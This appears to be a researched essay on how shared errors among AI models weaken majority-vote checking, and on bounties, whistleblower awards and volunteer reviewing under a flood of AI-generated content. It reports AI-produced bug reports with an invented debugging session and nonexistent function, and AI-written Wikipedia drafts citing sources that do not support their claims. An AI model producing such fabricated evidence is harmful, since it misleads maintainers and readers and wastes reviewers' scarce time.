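Professional bodies have so far applied existing duties to AI more often than they have created new ones. The General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI's help. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that a lawyer's duty of competence covers AI output, and that the amount of independent checking required depends on the tool and the task. Its opinions are advisory because state authorities discipline lawyers. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely and effectively. Pedersen and colleagues note that the curriculum also covers aversion to algorithms, because a doctor who ignores a good alert harms patients too.

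Responsibility gives professionals a reason to check AI's work, but it doesn't preserve their ability to do so. A doctor who always works with AI may not know how well they would perform without it. Colleges could require members to do some examinations unaided each year and publish the detection rates, much as the Norwegian trial did in its third phase. Where a registry already exists, this would need little new data beyond whether the AI was on. Some patients would lose the benefit of the AI, but in the Norwegian trial that benefit was large for inexperienced doctors and undetectable for experienced ones, so a college could begin with its senior members at little apparent risk. Trainees need unaided practice more, and a supervisor could watch with the AI on and point out anything they missed.

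## Shared errors when every checker uses similar AI models

A hospital with too few trained pharmacists might use AI for some of their checking. Querying another model costs very little, so the hospital could have nine models from different companies check each dosing rule and go with the majority. How much this helps depends on whether the nine models make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

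The French mathematician Condorcet set out the classic argument for majorities in 1785. Suppose each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. If each voter's chance is 70%, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and 98% with 25. This is why the 40 hospitals in the cascade example would rarely have been wrong if they had pooled their evidence.

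When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong majority decision. This matters when voters share a misconception. If most AI models give the same wrong answer to one question in ten, a large panel deciding by majority will get those questions wrong, so adding more models cannot raise its accuracy above 90%.

### The effective number of checkers

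Survey statisticians face the same problem, because ten interviews on one street provide less information about a country than ten in different towns. Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on sampling gives a correction that also works for checkers.

Suppose k checkers make errors with the same variance, σ², and the average correlation between two checkers' errors is r. The variance of their average error is

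σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For m fully independent checkers it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of checkers:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

| Checkers, k | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.391, even a thousand checkers carry less information than three independent ones.

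### Nine models worth about two

The last column of the table uses a correlation that Kohli measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three datasets, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset and treated the majority answer among 100 human annotators as correct.

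| Dataset | Best single model | Majority of nine | Predicted if independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |

The panel barely beat its best member on the first dataset and did worse on the other two. Even its unanimous verdicts on the first dataset were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

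Choosing models from different companies did not eliminate shared errors, since Claude and Gemini had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

People were more independent than the models. Ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice the models' figure. Kohli estimated this by drawing labels at random from the annotators' pooled answers, so the estimate applies to a panel of strangers. Nine pharmacists who trained at the same school might be less independent.

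A shared "error" here means a shared departure from what most annotators thought. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were claims of a contradiction where people saw none, so the models may define "contradiction" differently. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the effective number of votes was also only 1.99 on a test of choosing the better of two responses, which had fixed correct answers. But these are all short classification tasks and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figure of two votes may not apply to newer models or to a long clinical argument.

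### Accurate models share more of their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. People would probably exceed 33% too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when different companies had built them.

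Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers screening real résumés for the same job. Each employer used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Good screeners would also reject the same unsuitable people, but an applicant whom the models misjudge gains little from applying to 20 employers.

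Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They first tested ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two styles of prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They then tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation among these three models' errors was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

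Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose three models make independent errors, the key is wrong on 3% of questions, and each model appears to be wrong on 8%. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues found that adding mistakes to the key hardly changed their result for the small models, but those models made so many errors of their own that a few more would make little difference.

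Weak models can add independence without adding accuracy. The errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the most capable models, and adding five small models to a panel of six strong ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok. The mixed panel did better than those three on a second dataset, about safety, where even the strong models were often wrong.

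### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Peer review is a harder task. Individual AI reviews can be good, but they overlap more than human reviews do. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. However, two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

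Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had eight models review 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' did, but all eight models together were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans, and even their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

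In a further experiment, nine AI adjudicators read reviews of each paper and decided whether to accept it. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that, after reading AI reviews, all nine recommended accepting one paper that a conference had rejected. After reading the human reviews, most agreed with the rejection. Across all submissions, the nine unanimously disagreed with the conference's decision in 11.2% of cases after reading AI reviews and in 5.8% after reading human reviews.

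The conferences may have been wrong in some of these cases. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference gave some submissions to two committees, which reached different decisions on about 23% of them. The study's main measure of missed weaknesses also gives AI reviewers no credit for problems that only they noticed. Still, the study shows that changing the reviews can change a whole panel's verdict, so nine adjudicators who read the same AI reviews do not provide nine independent checks.

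### Where shared errors come from

AI models learn from much of the same text, and more and more of it comes from other models. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) compares AI reviewers trained on different mixtures of official reviews and reviews by an earlier model. Training on AI-written reviews narrowed the range of judgements, and another round of it narrowed the range further.

Developers also use similar training methods, though it is unclear how much this contributes to their models' shared errors. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models to choose the responses that people prefer, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That kind of training alone therefore does not explain why the most capable models err together.

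Checkers can also lose their independence by reading one another's conclusions. When the models in the peer review experiment did this, their scores moved closer together but no closer to those of human reviewers. As in an information cascade, the increased agreement did not reflect new evidence.

Human checkers become less independent if they consult the same models. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) compared reviews of the same paper at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The overlap between two reviewers' criticisms rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one. Reviewers made slightly more criticisms, but the average number of distinct criticisms across three reviews of a paper fell from 19.9 to 19.0.

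When a detector flagged two reviews of a paper as AI-written or AI-edited, their criticisms overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than those in two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, perhaps because some reviewers took ideas from AI and wrote them up in their own words. Gusev does not claim that AI caused the rise, and the measurement relied on an AI model to extract and match the criticisms. But if a hospital asks three pharmacists for their opinions, all three could be repeating the same chatbot's answer without the hospital knowing.

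### One global aggregator or many local ones

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model what happens when people learn from an AI that is itself learning from them. Everybody starts with one piece of evidence of equal quality, so the best possible conclusion is the simple average of all the evidence. People then revise their beliefs repeatedly:

new belief = (1 − β) × average belief of one's contacts + β × AI's answer,

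new AI answer = ρ × old AI answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of everyone's beliefs.

Here β is how much people rely on the AI, and a lower ρ means the AI updates faster. The weights in the second equation depend on how much each group contributes to the training data.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 10 of the 40 hospitals are rural and every hospital listens equally to all 40. Without AI, rural evidence gets 25% of the weight, as it should. Now add an AI that gives rural hospitals only 10% of the weight because they publish less, with β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7. The hospitals still reach agreement, but rural evidence ends up with 17.5% of the weight. Nobody could detect this shift from the final opinions, since they are all the same.

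If the other hospitals had been neglecting rural evidence, an AI that gave it more weight could have helped. But a developer rarely knows who listens to whom. When the AI updates too quickly, it learns largely from opinions it has already shaped, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that essentially no choice of weights then reliably improves learning across the range of networks they consider.

Local aggregators, each drawing on people who know about one topic, reliably improve learning in the model. One aggregator might learn from kidney units and another from children's hospitals, so an error about kidneys would have little effect on what people believe about children. Replacing these aggregators with a single global one worsens learning on at least one topic.

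The global aggregator could still do better overall by improving learning on the other topics. The model also leaves out any new evidence that arrives after the start. Hospitals can discover that a consensus is wrong by testing it on patients, if somebody still has a reason to run the test.

### Why nobody pays for a different checker

A hospital that can afford only one model will sensibly choose the most accurate. If all 40 hospitals do this, they will probably choose the same model or a few very similar ones, and they will all miss the same errors.

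Suppose, using invented figures, that the 40 hospitals encounter 100 flawed dosing rules a year and the best model misses five of them. A second model is less accurate overall but would catch two of those five. It costs $30,000 a year, and each extra flaw it catches saves every hospital $5,000 once somebody publishes the finding. The second model is therefore worth $10,000 a year to each hospital and $400,000 to all 40 together. No single hospital will buy it, although a chain that owned four would, because it would save $40,000.

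Diversity of methods is therefore a public good, like a published check. Developers have little reason to provide it either, since buyers usually compare models by average accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a model that is right where others fail from one with the same score that repeats their mistakes.

Users sometimes profit from choosing a different AI than their competitors. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Manish Raghavan in which players gain from being both accurate and distinctive, so the most accurate AI may not be the best choice. For example, an employer with an unusual screening tool might hire good applicants whom its rivals overlooked. Hospitals gain little from being different in this way because they do not compete to find errors in a dosing rule.

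### How to get independent evidence

If a pharmacist checks a random sample of answers, the results can expose a careless supplier and show how often a panel is unanimously wrong, but not which of the unchecked answers are wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend also using a trusted sample to choose a voting method, but when they tried this on eight new datasets, it selected a plain majority vote every time.

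AI cannot replace most of this human work when the models under test are as capable as the AI judge. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that no statistical correction can then reduce the number of trusted answers needed by more than half.

Some tools can test a claim directly, as proof checkers do in mathematics. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven AI models judge computer programs without running them. In one case, four models rejected a correct program, and one of the four supported its verdict with a mistaken derivation. Running the program on a few tests gave the right verdict.

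Shu then replaced one model's vote with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests. This left the effective number of checkers almost unchanged and could affect the verdict only where the vote was four to three. In those cases, replacing a vote on the winning side with the test result raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. Relying on the tests alone gave 87.6%. The comparison favours the tests, because they came from the full set that defined a correct program. But most of the panel's errors came with larger majorities, where one vote makes no difference. A hospital with good data on past patients should likewise let strong evidence from those data overrule its AI panel instead of counting it as a tenth vote.

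Specialised models may share more errors with ordinary language models than their design suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two models that give probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Ordinary language models repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by one of them, Jev, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other, a modified general language model, the figures were 87% and 48%. Both were much cheaper than the language models, but combining them with language models added at most 2.7 percentage points to the accuracy of the best single judge. A model trained on different evidence, such as laboratory measurements, might share fewer errors, but the study did not test one.

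Telling AI models to judge independently has not worked well so far. Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, reminders of missed weaknesses and instructions to resist conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. An organisation could instead appoint a person to argue against the consensus, as some intelligence agencies do.

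### Why good checkers often disagree

A hospital that did assemble an independent panel would often see its advisers disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a user would see at least two advisers on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, this happens in 61% of cases, even though the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

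Less accurate advisers split more often. As the number of advisers k grows, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (4p(1 − p))^(k/2), where p is each adviser's accuracy, and the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly as pᵏ. The two shrink equally fast when 4(1 − p) = p, or p = 80%. If the advisers are less accurate than that, a large enough panel is more likely to split visibly than to have a correct majority.

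A narrow vote should still make the hospital less confident. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84% when the vote is eight to six. A pharmacist with limited time could reasonably check the cases with narrow votes first.

Too little disagreement between models can also be a sign of shared errors. The nine models in Kohli's first dataset were each right about 68% of the time. If they had been independent and all the questions equally hard, they would have been unanimous on about 3% of the questions, but they were unanimous on 32%. Differences in difficulty explain part of the gap, but on 29 of the 1,000 questions all nine models gave the same wrong answer. A pharmacist who looked only at split votes would have missed all 29 errors.

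## Paying people to expose false claims

A pharmacist who earned money for each error found would have a reason to look beyond the split votes. Such a payment gives whoever exposes a false claim a share of what the exposure is worth to everybody. If a checker were sure that the $200,000 check of the dosing rule would save the 40 hospitals $800,000, and could keep more than a quarter of the savings, the checker would do the work without waiting for a hospital to order it. If the chance of success were only even, the checker would need more than half.

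Short sellers, whistleblowers and bug hunters all earn money more or less by exposing false claims. They differ in who pays them and who decides whether they are right.

### Short sellers

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. In a hypothetical case, an investigator suspects that a company trading at $50 a share has invented some of its customers. The investigator spends $60,000 on research, borrows 10,000 shares for a fee of $7,500, sells them for $500,000 and publishes the evidence. If the price falls to $35, buying the shares back costs $350,000, which leaves a profit of $82,500. The price has to fall by 13.5% for the investigator to break even. If it rises to $80 instead, the investigator loses $367,500, and the potential loss is unlimited because there is no cap on the share price.

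The other traders pay the investigator, since whoever bought the shares at $50 bears the loss. They also judge the investigator's findings, often within minutes. If the company has 100 million shares, its market value falls by $1.5 billion, and the investigator's $150,000 trading gain equals only 0.01% of that.

Short sellers seem to find real misconduct. Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou reported in 2010 that bets against companies that had misstated their accounts rose steadily over the 19 months before the public found out, and rose more when the misconduct was worse. The public also discovered misconduct sooner when short selling was heavier, although short sellers may simply prefer companies that are already close to exposure.

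Short sellers can profit from a false report if it lowers the share price. Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices typically fell and then sharply recovered, and unusual options trading suggested that some of the writers were profiting from the fall. Writers who use their real names have more to lose from being wrong, but it can be hard to determine whether even a well-known short seller is right. Hindenburg Research accused India's Adani Group of fraud in January 2023, and Adani's companies lost more than $100 billion in market value. Adani denied the accusations, and India's market regulator dismissed some of them in September 2025.

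Hindenburg said it had earned about $4.1 million in revenue from that campaign, before legal and research costs. Its founder, Nathan Anderson, closed the firm in January 2025. He cited the intensity of the work and said no particular threat had led to the decision.

Others have since turned to AI companies. In May 2026 Culper Research, a small firm, bet against the chipmaker Nvidia and published allegations that included the possible diversion of AI chips to China. Nvidia's shares had fallen about 25% by November 12, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Nvidia has a significant China problem’* (2026), and Hong (2026) wrote in *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* that the bet had paid off. A price can fall for many reasons in six months, so the profit doesn't show which allegations were right. In October Culper also disclosed a bet against Cerebras, another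 AI chipmaker, according to EconoTimes' *Culper Research Discloses Short Position in Cerebras Systems* (2026).

These bets are on what AI companies are worth. A short seller could profit from showing that a listed company had faked its sales or its safety tests, if investors cared. But nobody can sell short a dosing rule, a legal opinion or a journal article, and most false claims likewise have no traded price.

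### Whistleblower awards

Employees often know about a fraud long before outsiders do. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds that came to light in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees uncovered 17% of them, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. The three economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

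The prospect of a reward led employees to expose a larger share of frauds. The False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the US government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The law applies widely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries.

Congress created a similar programme at the SEC in 2010. A person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The offender's penalties fund the awards, and the SEC judges both the tip and the whistleblower's contribution. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person.

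The best evidence of an effect comes from a 2022 study by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee. The new programme changed less for companies that already faced similar incentives under state laws. Compared with these companies, the rest became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. Aiyesha Dey and colleagues studied court decisions that made False Claims Act suits more rewarding for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers then filed more suits, and a larger share of them settled. If the money had mainly attracted baseless accusations, we'd expect a smaller share to settle.

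Percentage awards have two limits that matter for AI. First, they depend on somebody collecting a large penalty. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. The penalties totaled $400,000, too little for any award. Most wrong answers from an AI assistant break no securities law and lead to no penalty. Second, tips take little effort to send. The SEC received about 25,000 in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

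### The curl bug bounty

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of security flaws in software. The software's owner or a donor pays, and the owner usually judges the reports. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its maintainers started their bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform for such programmes. Rewards ranged from about $500 for a minor flaw to, in theory, $10,000 for a critical one. For most of the programme's life, the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies.

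Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, called its bug bounty programme an astounding success after five and a half years. It had brought in 477 reports, of which 73 (15%) described real vulnerabilities and another 92 described ordinary bugs. Harry Sintonen alone had found 25 of the 69 flaws that earned a reward. Nearly two-thirds of the reports were worthless, but they were rarely a problem because the worst took only a few minutes to dismiss.

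AI made worthless reports harder to dismiss. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) describes a May 2025 report of an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, which included output from a debugging tool. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist, and the debugging session was fake. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for between half an hour and three hours, and some members had only three hours a week for curl. By July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine.

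Stenberg tried several remedies. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards.

Money may have been only part of the explanation. HackerOne's figures showed that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had no comparable rise in reports. Four days after the bounty ended, Stenberg wrote that early data suggested closing it might not make much difference.

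### When a report is worth reading

A report is worth reading only if

p × V > c,

where p is the chance that it is right, V is what a correct report is worth and c is the cost of reading it. If a report costs $200 to read and a real flaw is worth $5,000 to fix, the break-even chance is 200/5,000, or 4%. With these invented values, curl's record looks like this:

| Period | Share of reports confirmed | Average gain from reading one |
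|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | 15% | $550 |
| First half of 2025 | 5% | $50 |
| Stenberg's lowest estimate, February 2026 | 1 in 30 | −$33 |

The reward doesn't affect this calculation for society as a whole, because it only moves money from one person to another, but it does affect who sends reports. Someone who can produce a report at a cost of k will send it if p × B > k, where B is the reward. When finding a plausible flaw took $300 worth of work, a $500 reward attracted only people who thought they had at least a 60% chance of being right. If AI can write the report for $1, a 0.2% chance is enough. People then have a reason to send reports with between a 0.2% and 4% chance of being right, even though those reports aren't worth reading.

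A report must also be new, since a second report of the same flaw adds almost nothing. Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has for decades credited the first finder of each error in certain books with $2.56 (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #7*, 2026). In November 2026 he stopped looking at new reports until he could publish updated lists of known errors. He wrote in *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026) that readers with language models were sending reports much faster than he could read them, and that the vast majority of recent ones repeated earlier reports. The p in the formula therefore has to be the chance that a report is both right and new.

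### After the bounty, better reports and more of them

The curl project returned to HackerOne in March 2026 without restoring the rewards. The share of reports that were confirmed then rose to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and nearly every report showed signs of AI. By October, invented reports were practically gone, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026).

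Better AI is the most likely reason, because maintainers of dozens of other major projects noticed the same change. Ending the rewards may have helped too. Google still paid for flaws in its open-source software, and on October 1 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through that programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were not valid. The two programmes differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of money.

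Accurate reports became a heavier burden than fake ones. In May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that he spent almost all his days on them. The project took all of July off from vulnerability reports, a break its maintainers remembered as bliss. During one stretch of October, about ten reports arrived each day. On October 26 the project began handling all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) conceded that this would give attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

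Most of the flaws were minor. When Anthropic scanned curl at the project's request in November, it reported 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all, and the last would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number they confirmed. Some of the many other reports were important. In October curl fixed its first high-severity flaw in three years, after Stenberg and his colleagues brought a release forward because of one report (Stenberg, 2026).

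By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as in nearly seven years of paying for them. AI had made searching so easy that curl no longer needed a prize to attract searchers, but it did need people to read their reports. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones, and if one occupies four people for three hours each, at $67 an hour, reading it costs about $800. At that cost, a report needs a 16% chance of being confirmed for reading it to break even, which is slightly above the share that curl was confirming in the spring. Finding ordinary bugs is worth something too, so reading the reports was probably still worth the cost for curl's users as a group, although they weren't the ones doing it.

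### Paying reviewers of published research

Psychologists at the University of Bern have tried the same idea on scientific papers. Their project, ERROR, pays reviewers to look for mistakes in influential psychology papers, including their data, code and citations. Its stated budget is 250,000 Swiss francs from February 2024 to January 2028, all from a university fund.

A reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that grows with the severity of the errors. Authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The project's staff choose the papers, recruit the reviewers and decide how serious each error is. For the first review, the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack examined a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel and found only minor errors. Wessel then used a simulation to estimate the chance that at least one error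 remained in his data, and got 96%.

Unlike curl, ERROR attracted too few participants. It planned 100 reviews, but by August 2024 only 17 of the 134 selected papers had authors who had agreed to take part, according to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. An author gains at most 500 francs if the paper is sound and could face a retraction if it is not. Science reported in April 2026 that the money had not attracted enough reviewers either.

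The pay is modest for work that may require more technical knowledge than the authors have. Many people with that knowledge are doctoral students or postdocs, who could later need a job or a grant from the person they have corrected. A bonus of 2,500 francs is small next to that risk, whereas a whistleblower who loses a career may receive millions of dollars. Because the project asks authors for permission, the papers it reviews probably come from more careful researchers, so it may underestimate how common errors are.

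ERROR protected its reviewers' time by choosing which papers to examine and whom to pay. An open offer of cash for errors in any paper would attract far more submissions, and the project's staff would face the same problem as curl with a much smaller supply of experts. Paying someone to repeat a study avoids rewarding only bad news, but it costs far more per paper.

### Deposits, reputation scores and paid triage

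A refundable deposit would discourage people who don't believe in their own reports. If reporters lose a deposit of d when they are wrong, they will send a report only if

p × B > k + (1 − p) × d.

With a $500 reward and a $1 cost of writing, a deposit of about $20 raises the sender's break-even chance from 0.2% to 4%, the same as the reader's. An honest finder with a 15% chance of being right would still expect to gain $57. But the right deposit grows with the reward, and for a $10,000 reward it is about $416, which many good researchers could not risk. It is also easy to set the deposit too high. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 and paying back $20 for a real bug, which would deter anybody less than 50% sure.

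Stenberg rejected deposits because international payments, refunds and disputes would create more work, and because some people with genuine findings would stay away. Deposits also give the judge a reason to reject good reports. Since curl currently offers no reward, a deposit would charge people for helping.

Reputation scores make the reporter's record serve as the deposit. HackerOne lowers the score of anyone who submits an invalid report, but Stenberg found this a weak threat to people who could start again under another name. In July 2026 GitHub (2026) limited reporters without a sufficient record to a few submissions, up to four under HackerOne's rules. It also began paying proven researchers much more than newcomers, for example $20,000 instead of $5,000 for a serious flaw. The owner of an established account then has something to lose. Newcomers can still open several accounts, but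 each allows at most four submissions for a smaller reward. Ticong (2026) reported in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* that Apple instead capped the number of reports each researcher could have open at once.

Another approach is to reduce the work of reading submissions. A working demonstration of the flaw lets maintainers test a claim before they study the argument for it, and Stenberg says AI now often produces good demonstrations. Proposed changes to curl's code must pass about 200 automatic test jobs before anyone looks at them. These tests show whether something goes wrong, but not whether it endangers anybody. AI reports most often fail on that second point.

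The last repair is to pay people to sort and assess the reports. At $200 per report, reading one a day would cost $73,000 a year, about five times what curl's bounty paid out in an average year. Bounty funds have mostly paid for discovery. The Internet Bug Bounty spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The fund stopped taking submissions in 2026 because AI had upset that balance, and the Node.js project, which relied on it, had to pause its own bounty.

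A large company can afford both to pay bounties and to check the reports they attract. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, though it closed part of its open-source programme. The curl project sells support contracts, and in July it ignored vulnerability reports from everyone except customers who had one. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought this might persuade more companies to sign up, but none did.

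## Volunteer checkers under the load of AI-generated content

Curl's maintainers kept reading reports even though no new customers paid them to. Wikipedia's editors, scientific referees and the people who rate fact-checks on X also do most of their checking for free.

### Why people check without pay

Some volunteers check things because they need the result themselves. A programmer who tests a published fix before using it can easily add a comment if it fails. Others enjoy the status or the company. Jana Gallus gave symbolic awards to randomly chosen newcomers on the German-language Wikipedia, and reported in 2017 that the awards raised the share who stayed active by about 20%.

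Volunteers also like to have readers. In 2005 the Chinese government blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia in mainland China. Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that contributors elsewhere, who could still use the site, cut their contributions by about 43%. Under the free-rider argument, they should have contributed more, since they had fewer other people to rely on.

Any number of people can read a checked article, but an hour a volunteer spends on a fake reference can't be spent checking anything else. Volunteers' attention is therefore a common-pool resource, like a fishing ground: many people can use it, and each use leaves less for the others. Overload can also drive volunteers away. Suppose 100 volunteers handle 1,000 submissions a week, and a tenth of them quit each week that the load exceeds 12 per person. Nobody quits if submissions rise to 1,150, but at 1,300 the load is 13 per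 person, so ten people quit. The other 90 then face more than 14 each, and nine more quit the next week.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features that the lasting ones tended to share:

1. clear limits on who may use the resource
2. rules that suit local conditions and link what people take to what they contribute
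3. a say in the rules for the people they bind
4. monitoring by users or by people who answer to them
5. penalties that start small and grow
6. cheap ways to settle disputes
7. outside authorities that let users organise themselves
8. in large systems, smaller groups nested within bigger ones

Most of these can work online, where monitoring is often easier because every edit leaves a record. The first two are the hardest to achieve because, while villagers knew whose cows were on the pasture, a stranger with a chatbot can submit ten articles, check nothing in return and come back under another name.

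### Wikipedia

Most edits to the English-language Wikipedia appear immediately. A program called ClueBot NG scores them and undoes the most obvious vandalism within seconds. Volunteers watch a list of recent changes, compare the old and new text, and keep, correct or undo each edit they examine. People who keep making bad edits get warned and eventually blocked. New articles enter a separate queue, and Wikipedia asks search engines not to list them until a patroller approves them or 90 days pass.

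AI-written articles are harder for Wikipedia patrollers to spot than obscenities because they look finished. Creston Brooks and colleagues used AI detectors set to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, and these flagged about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. One reviewer described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", according to *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*.

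Unsupported claims that cite real sources are a worse problem than invented references. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students write for Wikipedia, examined 178 articles by its participants that an AI detector had flagged. It reported in January 2026 that only 7% had fake references, but more than two-thirds contained claims that their cited sources did not support. These claims are harder to catch because a patroller can often expose a nonexistent paper with one search, but has to read a real one to check whether it supports the claim.

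Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a seven-day discussion, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. In August 2025 editors let administrators skip the discussion for articles with leftover chatbot phrases or fabricated citations. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of a computer science article that cited beetle research. The rule saves a lot of time on careless submissions, but it doesn't help with careful fakes that lack these signs.

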